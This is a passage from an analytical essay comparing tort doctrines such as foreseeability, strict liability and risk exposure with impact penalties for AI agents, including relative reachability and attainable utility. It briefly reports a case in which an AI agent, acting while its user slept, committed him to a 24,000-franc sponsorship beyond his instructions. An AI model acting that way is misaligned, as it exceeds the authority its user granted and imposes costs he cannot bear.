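Another suggestion, from *Low impact artificial intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), is to describe the world less finely. For example, a shop does not need to model each customer to predict its sales. Lindner and colleagues see two difficulties. Chaotic effects, such as a change in the weather, can be large enough to appear even in a coarse description. An advanced agent might also refine its description to improve its predictions, and the designer would then lose control over the level of detail.

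They find more promise in another of Armstrong and Levinstein's ideas, comparing probabilities instead of individual histories. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. By next year, the weather following the robot's walk is independent of the weather that would have occurred without the walk. On any given day, the chance that it rains in only one of the two histories is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Now suppose a different robot seeds clouds and raises the chance of rain to 40%.

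| Action | Chance of rain | Chance that the day differs from the baseline | Change in the chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Walk across the field | 30% | 0.42 | 0 |
| Seed the clouds | 40% | 0.46 | 0.10 |

A penalty that compares histories is nearly as large for the walk as for the cloud seeding, while one that compares probabilities is zero for the walk. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had built a penalty of this kind.

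The method depends on what the agent treats as unknown. Lindner and colleagues would average over every disturbance that does not come from the agent, such as other people's movements. But an agent that could predict those movements would have to ignore what it knew. Suppose it could tell that one path across the field would lead to a hurricane and that a slightly longer path would not. Both paths leave the chance of a hurricane unchanged when averaged over everyone else's movements, so neither gets a penalty. The Hand formula would require the longer path if it were applied with the agent's superior knowledge.

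No system can trace a hurricane to a footstep, but a designer would face the same choice with effects that a system can predict. A traffic system might predict that holding a van for ten seconds will put it in the path of a particular cyclist. If the penalty averages over where cyclists usually are, it leaves out the collision. If it uses everything the system can predict, it includes the collision along with countless harmless changes in who passes whom. To penalize only the collision, someone has to tell the system that injuries matter and chance encounters mostly do not.

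### Whose foresight should count

Courts avoid part of this difficulty by asking only whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), which Rane recounts, a company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat with gasoline on its fur ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The court held the company liable because anyone could have foreseen an explosion, even though nobody could have foreseen the burning rat. An agent that considered only kinds of harm could ignore the weather when crossing a field, but it would still consider trampled crops, because walking through a field makes that kind of damage more likely.

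Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly the court describes the kind of harm. If the *Wagon Mound* court had treated all damage from spilled oil as one kind, the ship's operators would probably have had to pay for the fire. With a broad enough description, every harm would count as foreseeable, because everyone can foresee that something may go wrong.

The legal scholar Anat Lior has argued that developers can foresee failures of alignment as a class, even if they cannot foresee a particular one. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that this may help establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not divide the blame among several people. One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship he could not afford.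 Both the man and the developer could have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions, so foreseeability does not determine which of them should bear the loss.

Yao would instead require developers to build agents that ask before taking any high-risk action, defined as one that is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences. The agent would also have to show how uncertain it is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that a court could use to work out who had authorized what. This works well for a sponsorship contract, but every step a robot takes in a field counts as irreversible and as affecting third parties, so the designer still has to decide which effects the robot should ask about.

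Rane proposes holding AI systems to at least the standard of a reasonable person doing the same job, such as a nurse who diagnoses sepsis. This would also solve the butterfly problem, since no reasonable person thinks about next year's weather before crossing a field. But if the human standard were also the maximum, the agent that knew of the 2% risk could ignore it, because a person would have relied on the general estimate of 0.1%. Rane avoids this by treating the standard as a minimum, but a minimum does not determine how much more is required of an agent that foresees more than a person.

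A human standard also reflects the judgments of a particular community. Rane gives the example of a US-built system that searches drone footage of African national parks for poachers. Farmers along the park borders often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and the system may not distinguish these farmers from poachers.

Mukherjee and Chang would use the system's own predictions as evidence of what its developer should have known. If a drug company's trial data predicted a side effect, the company cannot claim it was unforeseeable. They would treat an AI developer the same way if its system had recorded a warning or a risk score. A logged risk estimate of 2% would therefore be evidence that the developer should have taken precautions against that risk.

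Mukherjee and Chang would also count knowledge contained in the training data in deciding what was foreseeable. This goes too far unless courts limit it, because a language model trained on much of the public internet has processed descriptions of nearly every known hazard, and its developer could hardly claim that any of them was unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave the limits to the courts.

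Using logs as evidence may also discourage developers from keeping them. Yao answers that a court could hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging. This would not affect a developer whose system never made the forecast. However, a court might reason, as Hand did about the radios, that a careful developer would have had the system make the forecast.

The system's predictions may also be wrong. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian who was trapped beneath it after a collision. According to Mukherjee and Chang, the car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and began a routine manoeuvre to pull over. If the system's forecasts were the only test of foresight, the software's mistake would count in the developer's favour.

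A court can avoid that result by treating a reasonable person's foresight as the minimum standard and raising it when the system knew more, much as the rule on superior knowledge already does for people. A designer could copy this by having the agent use the higher of its own risk estimate and the general one. But the agent would then take needless precautions where it correctly judged that there was no danger. If the precaution in the earlier example cost 5 instead of 50, the general estimate of 0.1% would require it at all 1,000 sites, for a total of 5,000, although only 50 of them are dangerous. To spend only 250, the agent would have to act on its own judgment that the other 950 sites are safe, as the Cruise car acted on its own judgment when it pulled over.

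## Liability without fault for dangerous activities

A person who takes reasonable care owes nothing in negligence, even if someone is hurt. For some dangerous activities, the law removes this defence. Someone who blasts rock or keeps a tiger has to pay for any harm that results, however careful they were. An impact penalty also does not depend on care, so a robot that breaks a vase loses the same amount of reward whether or not it tried to avoid breaking it.

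### The reservoir and the mine

The modern rule comes from an English dispute over a flooded coal mine. John Rylands and his partner hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill. The site lay above five old mine shafts filled with soil and rubbish. The builders apparently noticed the shafts but took too little care, while the mill owners knew of no weakness. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts, ran along disused tunnels and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine.

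In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held the mill owners liable. Lord Cairns and Lord Cranworth adopted a rule Mr Justice Blackburn had stated in the court below, that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do damage if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Blackburn's examples included cattle, sewage and the fumes of an alkali works.

Cairns applied the rule only to what he called a non-natural use of land, and illustrated this limit with two earlier cases about neighbouring mines. In one, the owner of the higher mine was not liable when he dug out all his coal, leaving no barrier, and water seeped into the lower mine. In the other, the owner of the higher mine was liable when he pumped up water that then ran into the lower one, although he had worked his mine properly. An inaction baseline would count both floods, because the first owner's coal would have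 held back the water if he had left it in place. Cranworth explained that the first owner had a right to remove all his coal, so even a rule that ignores care depends on first deciding what owners are entitled to do.

### Which activities are abnormally dangerous

American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for them to consider:

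- how high the risk of harm is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The last factor openly requires a judgment about what matters. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010) omits it, along with the suitability of the place. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) sets out the two conditions of the newer test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

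This test is shorter, but a judge still has to decide how much risk is highly significant and what counts as common. A single company's gas pipes can count as common if they run all over town. Courts have also treated dams, crop irrigation and firework displays as common, and have disagreed about spraying pesticides. Shavell thinks the law should drop the second condition, because a blast is no less dangerous to the neighbours when many other firms are blasting too. He found no other country with that condition. In France, people are generally liable without fault for harm done by things under their control, and a leading case from 1930 concerned an ordinary delivery truck.

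In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*, a plane crashed onto someone's property, and the majority of the Washington Supreme Court declined to class flying as abnormally dangerous. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was only sorting the facts under a label, and that whether the owner and pilot should pay an innocent person on the ground was "a policy question".

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows how much a judge may have to weigh when deciding whether to impose liability without fault. A chemical manufacturer shipped 20,000 gallons of toxic, flammable acrylonitrile by rail. The tank car leaked in a yard just outside Chicago, and the clean-up cost the railway that ran the yard nearly $1 million. The railway argued that the manufacturer should pay without proof of negligence. The trial judge agreed, but Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals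 court, did not. He reasoned that acrylonitrile does not corrode a sound tank car, so ordinary care would have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough.

Posner also considered whether strict liability might usefully reroute the traffic. He doubted it, because the country's railways converge on Chicago and a detour could mean longer journeys on worse track. He suggested that the houses near the yard might be in the wrong place, rather than the chemical. Like Coase, he treated the conflict as one that either side could have avoided. Whether the chemical or the houses should move depends on how valuable each is in its current location.

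### How much of an activity people undertake

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the main economic argument for strict liability. Negligence law gives drivers a reason to drive carefully, but not to drive less. Careful driving still causes some accidents, and a careful driver doesn't pay for them, so she may go out on a whim even when the risk to pedestrians outweighs her enjoyment. Under strict liability she pays for every accident she causes, so she considers the risk before setting out.

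In Shavell's later article, careful driving on a trip costs the driver $50 in effort, and the trip still causes an expected $70 of harm to others. The table applies these figures to three trips with invented benefits.

| Benefit to the driver | Benefit minus all costs | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $80 | She goes | She goes |
| $100 | −$20 | She goes | She stays at home |
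| $40 | −$80 | She stays at home | She stays at home |

The rules differ on the middle trip. Negligence law could in principle treat a pointless journey as careless, but courts seldom know what a journey is worth to the person making it.

Strict liability can also improve care itself, because some precautions can't be proved in court, such as how often a driver checked her mirrors. A blasting firm that pays for all the harm it does will spend $1,000 on a safety barrier that prevents $5,000 of expected harm, but will not spend another $1,000 on a second barrier that prevents only $500. The court doesn't have to know that barriers exist, only how much harm occurred.

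### Comparing strict liability with a penalty

An impact penalty works much like strict liability. Its designer doesn't have to list precautions, since the agent will find whichever ones reduce its penalty by more than they reduce its reward. The agent will give up a task only when the remaining penalty outweighs the task's value. Suppose an agent chooses among the same three trips and its penalty is $\beta$ times the expected harm. With $\beta = 1$ it makes only the first trip, like a strictly liable driver. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.1, it gives up that trip too, because $200 - 50 - 70\beta$ is then negative. The designer can choose any value of $\beta$, whereas a court that awards full compensation in effect fixes it at 1.

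The comparison assumes that the penalty measures harm. A court applying strict liability values a person's injury. Designers of impact penalties have to use a deviation measure instead, and this is the part they have found hardest to define without human values. The timing also differs. A driver may forecast what she will owe, but the court later awards damages for what actually happened. If an agent fails to predict a harm, the penalty may never count it.

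A court also awards the damages to the victim, whereas a penalty is only a number in the agent's objective, so the owner of the broken vase gets nothing. Leaving victims uncompensated is a serious defect in a system of justice, but it can help prevent accidents, because compensation can encourage victims to take too many risks. Suppose a pedestrian would gain $50 from a walk, spends $10 on taking care and faces $70 in expected injuries. If drivers have to compensate her in full for her injuries, she gains $40 by going, although the walk causes a net loss of $30.

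Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. An impact penalty can make both bear it, since the agent loses reward for the full harm and the victim still suffers it. Shavell thinks victims' financial incentives matter less than injurers', because people already have good reason to avoid being hit by a car.

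Strict liability also covers fewer kinds of harm than a penalty does. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), a company was blasting to build a logging road more than two miles from a mink farm in Washington State. The noise and vibration frightened the mother mink, and they killed their kittens. The trial judge held the company liable for kittens lost after the farmer told it about the problem. The state's Supreme Court reversed the award. It reasoned that blasting is abnormally dangerous because it throws debris and shakes buildings, while this loss came from the nervous temperament of mink.

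This limit resembles the rule that a hunter who hands a child a gun isn't liable if she drops it on her toe. The company knew about the mink by then, so the limit did not depend on foresight. A penalty with an inaction baseline would count every dead mink kitten, if its deviation measure registered them at all, because the kittens would have lived if nobody had blasted. To copy the court's limit, a designer would have to specify which kinds of harm make blasting dangerous.

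### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems, like blasting or keeping a tiger. He builds on Shavell's point about activity. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, he expects courts to check whether an AI developer followed the usual safety practices, but not whether it should have released a system it did not understand.

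Weil thinks that following the usual practices may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and strict liability would give developers a reason to use that knowledge. He argues that if a system's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue.

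Courts might not agree to this extension. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, thought that frontier AI could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, but noted that courts are reluctant to add to the list. A legislature could add it by statute. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, would classify the development, training and release of frontier models as abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

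### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

One of those three authors, Ketan Ramakrishnan, has since made a detailed case for negligence liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He focuses on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people use for many purposes. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into databases and steals from someone's crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, and he doubts any court would accept that.

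His central objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose that answering a question about safe doses of a medicine is worth 100 to the people who ask, earns the developer 10 and causes an expected harm of 20. A strictly liable developer would have the model refuse because it would expect to lose 10 by answering, even though a court applying a negligence standard could find the answer justified because its value to users exceeds the expected harm.

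Shavell's solution is to keep strict liability and subsidize activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the model responds to this question. The developer would need a subsidy for giving this kind of answer in these circumstances, and Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to create one so specific. A designer who uses an impact penalty can add such a subsidy by rewarding the agent for its good side effects. But the designer must then list those effects, and the penalty was meant to make such a list unnecessary.

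Strict liability might apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan accepts that this rule would be narrower, but finds its limits unclear. If it covers a model that can attack a power grid on its own, a court must decide whether it also covers one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. He argues that the only reasonable way to draw the line is to consider how much harm each capability is likely to cause and how strong the case for releasing it is. Courts openly consider the same factors in negligence cases. They would therefore be considering the community's interest, which section 20 removed from the test, when they decided which capabilities count as abnormally dangerous.

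Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's account of negligence. Weil argues, in a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court could not name any reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a system can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no lawsuit in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. That is weak evidence about future disasters, because many of the early lawsuits concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, a danger developers already knew about.

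### Harm too large to pay for

Weil and Ramakrishnan agree that a company has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns, calculated here from his figures, add each programme's cost to the expected loss.

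| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus all expected harm | Cost plus the developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one because the developer can lose no more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a reason to do more, since it can escape liability by being careful. His figures support this if the court requires the advanced programme, because the developer will pay $50 million for it to avoid an expected total cost of $60 million. They don't support it if the court requires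 the comprehensive programme, because the developer then does better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

Weil proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. He acknowledges that this depends on there being enough of these accidents. With 1,000 for every catastrophe, the damages could account for a disaster 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable loss, but with only ten they would probably be too small to deter the worst risks. An impact penalty avoids this problem because it can reduce an agent's reward in proportion to the whole $200 billion, whatever its owner can afford.

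### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Its standard falls between negligence and strict liability, because an injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless but must still show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

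The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes purely economic loss, property used only for professional purposes, and data used even partly for professional purposes. A court can ignore how careful the manufacturer was, but it still has to decide what safety people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Where it remains, it could protect developers from paying for the unpredictable failures that Weil most wants them to pay for.

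## Whether exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm

Negligence and strict liability normally apply only once somebody suffers an injury, but many dangerous acts injure nobody. Suppose a robot can do a warehouse job in two ways. The first is certain to break one vase, and the second has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing down a shelf of a thousand vases. The robot chooses the second, and the shelf doesn't fall.

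Both methods break one vase on average, so a before-the-fact penalty of one point per vase expected to break is the same for both. An after-the-fact penalty of one point per vase that actually breaks is zero for the lucky robot. The owners of the vases on the shelf never learn of the danger. If exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm, the robot harmed all of them, and the after-the-fact penalty doesn't count that harm.

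### Compensation for people who are not yet ill

Courts face this question when people have swallowed or inhaled something poisonous but are still healthy. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1987), 339 residents sued a township whose badly run landfill had leaked chemicals into their wells. They had drunk the water for up to six years, and four of the twelve chemicals were known carcinogens. The courts dealt with each kind of loss separately.

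| Claim | Jury's award | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months without running water | $5,396,940 | Allowed |
| Future medical checks | $8,204,500 | Allowed |
| Distress at having drunk the water | $2,056,480 | Refused |
| The added risk of disease | None, as the judge had dismissed the claim | Refused |

The residents' claim for distress failed because a state statute protects public bodies from most claims for pain and suffering. According to the law reporter ELR's summary, *Ayers v. Jackson, Township of* (1983), the trial judge had dismissed the claim for the risk itself as too speculative and noted that anyone who became ill could sue then. The court could allow the claim for medical checks, about $24,000 per resident, without deciding whether risk is a harm, because the residents needed the checks immediately.

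In *Mauro*, a 1989 asbestos case, the same court described the risk it had refused to compensate in *Ayers* as "unquantified". But quantifying the risk was not enough, because the court held that Mauro could recover for a future cancer only if he was more likely than not to develop it. Under that rule, a plaintiff with a 40% risk of cancer receives no compensation for the cancer, while one with a 60% risk can receive a full award.

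Other courts have refused even the claims that New Jersey allowed. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a pipefitter who had worked in asbestos dust at Grand Central Terminal feared cancer but had no symptoms. The US Supreme Court refused him both damages for the fear and a lump sum for medical checks, partly because so many people have had some contact with dangerous substances. In *Rothwell* (2007), the workers had pleural plaques, which are symptomless scars on the membrane around the lungs that show past exposure to asbestos. They argued that the plaques, the risk of serious disease and their anxiety together made up an injury, even if none did so alone. The House of Lords disagreed, though the Scottish Parliament reversed the result for Scotland two years later.

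British courts have used risk to divide liability once someone is ill. Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that asbestos causes, and if a victim worked for several careless employers, nobody can tell whose asbestos caused it. *Fairchild* (2002) let the victim sue any employer that had materially increased the risk. *Barker v Corus* (2006) then limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, although Parliament soon restored full liability for this disease. Lord Hoffmann explained the result in *Barker* by treating the risk itself as the damage. But even on his account, a worker who never became ill had no claim.

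A court that waits for disease and then asks what probably caused it can make a polluter pay for too few cases or too many. Suppose a town would have had 10 cases of a cancer anyway, and a factory's emissions add 4. The chance that the factory caused any particular case is 4 in 14, or 29%, so nobody can show that it probably did, and the factory pays nothing. If the emissions add 11 cases, the chance is 11 in 21, or 52%, and the factory pays for all 21. A court that charged for risk would make it pay for 4 cases in the first example and 11 in the second.

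Such a court could also collect the money before anyone became ill. If the 4 extra cases were spread by chance among 10,000 people and each case caused a loss of $1 million, everyone exposed would receive $400. The philosopher David McCarthy has suggested that liability rests on a norm like this, which makes people responsible for the risks they impose. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend his theory against the objection that it conflicts with central features of negligence law. The main practical drawback is that the four people who become ill would each receive only $400 toward a loss of $1 million.

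### PFAS and the right to sue

American states still disagree about whether a defendant who exposes healthy people to a risk must pay for their medical checks. In *Henry v. Dow Chemical* (2005), Michigan's Supreme Court refused to make a polluter pay for checks on people exposed to dioxin on a river's flood plain. In *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a similar claim by long-term smokers who had no diagnosed cancer and wanted lung scans.

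Recent cases often concern PFAS, a family of thousands of common industrial chemicals. New Hampshire's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that people without a present injury cannot claim the cost of testing, even if exposure has raised their risk of disease (NHPR, *NH Supreme Court rules against medical monitoring for people exposed to toxins*, 2023). The state's legislature had passed a bill in 2020 to allow such claims, but the governor vetoed it (Insurance Journal, 2023). Delaware's Supreme Court also held in 2023 that an increased risk of illness is not itself an injury (MGKF Litigation Blog).

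The largest of these cases began with Kevin Hardwick, an Ohio firefighter who had used foam containing PFAS and had five of the chemicals in his blood. In 2022 a federal judge let him sue on behalf of Ohioans whose blood contained as little as 0.05 parts per trillion of one PFAS and the same amount of any other. According to National Law Review's *Hardwick PFAS Case*, the appeal court worried that medical checks for the group could cost tens of billions of dollars. It dismissed the case in 2023 because Hardwick had not traced the chemicals in his blood to the companies he was suing. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, points out that the court did not decide whether having the chemicals in his blood was an injury.

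Regulators can act before anyone is injured. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a rule that helps the US government make companies pay to clean up two PFAS chemicals. As Chemical Processing's *Court upholds EPA's PFOA, PFOS Superfund designation* explains, it was enough for the Environmental Protection Agency to reasonably find that releases of the chemicals may present a substantial danger.

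*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) drew a similar line within the courts. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. For 6,332 of them, there was no evidence that the bureau had sent the false report to any business during the period in dispute. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that these people could not claim damages in federal court, because the risk had not materialized. It accepted that a person facing a sufficiently imminent harm may ask a court to prevent it. An agent choosing its next action is like a court deciding whether to prevent a harm, so the ruling against damages for past risks gives it no reason to ignore a present risk.

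### Whether a risk makes anyone worse off

Philosophers have concentrated on pure risks, which injure nobody and which the people exposed never learn about. Most accept Feinberg's view that a harm sets back a person's legitimate interest, so they disagree about whether a pure risk does this. Finkelstein (2003) argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* that it does, because people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks and would prefer not to face a chance of injury, so imposing one on them leaves them worse off.

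The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm. He argues that people have an interest in avoiding risks only because they have an interest in avoiding injuries. The law may give people a right not to be exposed to risk, but someone can violate that right without doing harm. *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) supports a similar conclusion with an example. A person who wants an apple that is too high to reach also wants a ladder. Getting both does not make her better off than someone who can pick an apple without a ladder, although she has satisfied two desires instead of one. Bowen thinks that the desire to avoid risk, like the desire for a ladder, matters only as a means to something else.

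Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), asks when a risk would begin to harm someone. In Rowe's example, Beth points a gun at Adam, who doesn't know she is there, and connects it to a lottery machine that will fire it if ball 13 comes out. If a perfect predictor could tell, once the balls were spinning, that ball 13 would not come out, someone who knew this and looked after Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that Beth wrongs Adam but that the risk doesn't harm him.

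Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the probability of an event is the best judgment anyone could make from all the relevant facts. If a perfect prediction is possible, the probability that the gun will fire is zero and Adam faces no risk. If it isn't possible, the risk depends on facts about the machine, much as temperature depends on facts about the air, and it can set back Adam's interest in safety even if he never learns of it. This answers Rowe's objection, but it makes the harm depend on how predictable the world is. If every event were predictable in principle, no near miss would have been a risk. An agent also cannot make the best possible judgment, so its penalty has to use its own estimates. Rowe's argument that a risk existing only in someone's mind cannot harm anyone applies to those estimates.

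John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing someone to a risk harms them by reducing their autonomy. People need an adequate range of worthwhile options to direct their own lives, and a risk can make an option unsafe without their knowledge. If Beth sets a trap on a path, Adam can no longer walk there safely, even if he never goes that way.

Bowen objects with the case of a housemate who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman. The gun doesn't fire, and it is hard to name an option she lost. A baby has no autonomy to lose, but playing roulette on a baby is clearly just as serious. Bowen concludes that imposing a risk matters morally for some reason other than being a harm. These cases do not undermine Oberdiek's explanation of the trap, but they show that lost options cannot fully explain what is wrong with imposing risks.

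### How risk enters an impact penalty

Relative reachability and attainable utility also measure lost options, and they can register a risk before anything breaks. Suppose a robot moves a vase from a table to a wobbly shelf, where the vase has a 10% chance of falling before the robot can retrieve it. Without discounting, a state's reachability is the probability that the robot can reach it, so the reachability of states with the vase back on the table drops from 1 to 0.9 as soon as the robot lets go. The robot loses reward at that moment, whether or not the vase falls.

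Krakovna and colleagues did not test this effect. Their program assumed that actions have predictable outcomes, so it treated a route between two states as reliable once the agent had travelled it. After one lucky retrieval, it would have treated the vase on the shelf as fully recoverable.

These penalties measure what the agent could still do, whereas Oberdiek's view concerns what the person at risk could do. If the robot sets a trap that it could always remove in time, a penalty that compares only present reachability is zero, even though a walker who doesn't know about the trap is in danger. Oberdiek also requires the options to be worthwhile, which someone has to judge, while relative reachability counts every state equally. The penalties can cover a risk to a baby or a sleeping woman, which his account has difficulty covering, but they don't distinguish it from a risk to a vase.

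If all states count equally, the warehouse robot makes half of them unreachable by breaking one vase, since each vase is either whole or broken for good. Breaking $k$ vases makes a share of $1 - 2^{-k}$ unreachable, which is almost 1 for a thousand vases. The table compares this with an attainable-utility penalty that has one auxiliary goal per vase, to keep it whole.

| Average penalty | Break one vase for certain | Take the one-in-a-thousand chance |
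|---|---|---|
| One point per broken vase | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Attainable utility, one goal per vase | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Relative reachability penalizes a robot much less for risking a thousand vases than for breaking one. Krakovna's group introduced the measure because simpler ones gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Under relative reachability, the penalty for breaking a hundred is larger, but in this example only about twice the penalty for breaking one.

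Attainable utility can also fail to penalize a gamble because each $Q$ in the formula that Turner and colleagues use is already an average over the states that might follow an action. Suppose an action is equally likely to raise the agent's ability to achieve a goal from 0.5 to 0.9 or to lower it to 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so the penalty is zero. A penalty calculated from the state that actually follows would be 0.4 in either case.

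An after-the-fact penalty doesn't necessarily make an agent reckless, because an agent that maximizes its average reward takes possible losses into account. But if it learns only from experience, it may never encounter a rare loss. A robot that practised the risky method 500 times would have about a 61% chance of never seeing the shelf fall, in which case it would learn that the method carried no penalty.

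Richens and colleagues calculate harm both before and after the outcome. Their Treatment 2, which kills some patients, does not harm a patient who recovers. But its expected harm before anyone takes it gives a doctor a reason to avoid it, even if the risk itself is not a harm.

Avoiding expected harm is also different from avoiding uncertainty. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, and her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could cancel the investment and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. Cancelling removes the uncertainty, but by their formula its expected harm is about $51, because Alice would often have received more than $80. The trade leaves her just as uncertain and has an expected harm of zero.

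A designer who accepted Finkelstein's view would have to add a penalty for the exposure itself to the expected loss. With a penalty of one point per vase, the warehouse robot would then choose to break one vase for certain, because the other method has the same expected loss plus the harm of putting a thousand vases at risk.

### Whether a threshold can leave out the stakes

If a designer tells an agent to ignore any risk below some probability, the ignored risks can add up to serious harm across many people or actions. Suppose a factory's emissions give each of 10 million people a one-in-a-million chance of fatal cancer. An agent that ignores any risk to a person below one in 100,000 will ignore ten expected deaths. A threshold applied to each action causes a similar problem, because an agent that takes 5,000 actions, each with an independent 0.05% chance of disaster, has about a 92% chance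 of causing at least one.

Without a threshold, the agent has to add up every tiny risk it can foresee, and the total may stop it from making an ordinary delivery. The best argument for a value-agnostic threshold is that very small probabilities are mostly errors in the agent's model. A designer could measure the model's usual error and have the agent ignore any probability smaller than that, without asking what anyone cares about. This would be sensible for broken vases but harder to accept for a possible epidemic, where even a doubtful estimate of one in a million may justify a closer look.

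Legal thresholds usually specify how serious the possible harm must be. Vermont passed a law in 2022 that lets healthy people claim the cost of medical checks. As Jenner & Block's *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring* explains, they must show, among other requirements, that they were exposed more than the general population and that their risk of a serious disease has increased. If a polluter exposed the whole population equally, claimants might not meet the first condition.

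In the *Benzene* case of 1980, the US Supreme Court's leading opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be significant. The severity of the harm matters as well as its probability, since few people would call a one-in-a-thousand chance of a chipped cup significant. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that the case encouraged regulators to rely on statistical frequencies of this kind, and that the practice has no moral basis.

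A threshold on expected loss would account for both probability and size, but the designer would need a way to measure the size of a loss. If the designer used relative reachability, a threshold of 0.01 would make the warehouse robot avoid breaking one vase but ignore the danger to the other thousand.

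## Irreversible effects in precautionary law and in reachability penalties

A designer who does not know what people value could still tell an agent to preserve options people may later want. This is the strongest argument for a value-agnostic standard, because not knowing what people value is the reason for the rule. Economists developed a version of this argument for decisions about wild land, and parts of environmental law follow the same reasoning. Relative reachability and attainable utility implement it as a penalty on the agent.

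### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argue that it can be worth paying to postpone an irreversible decision. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes their example, a virgin redwood forest that an authority could keep for recreation or open to logging.

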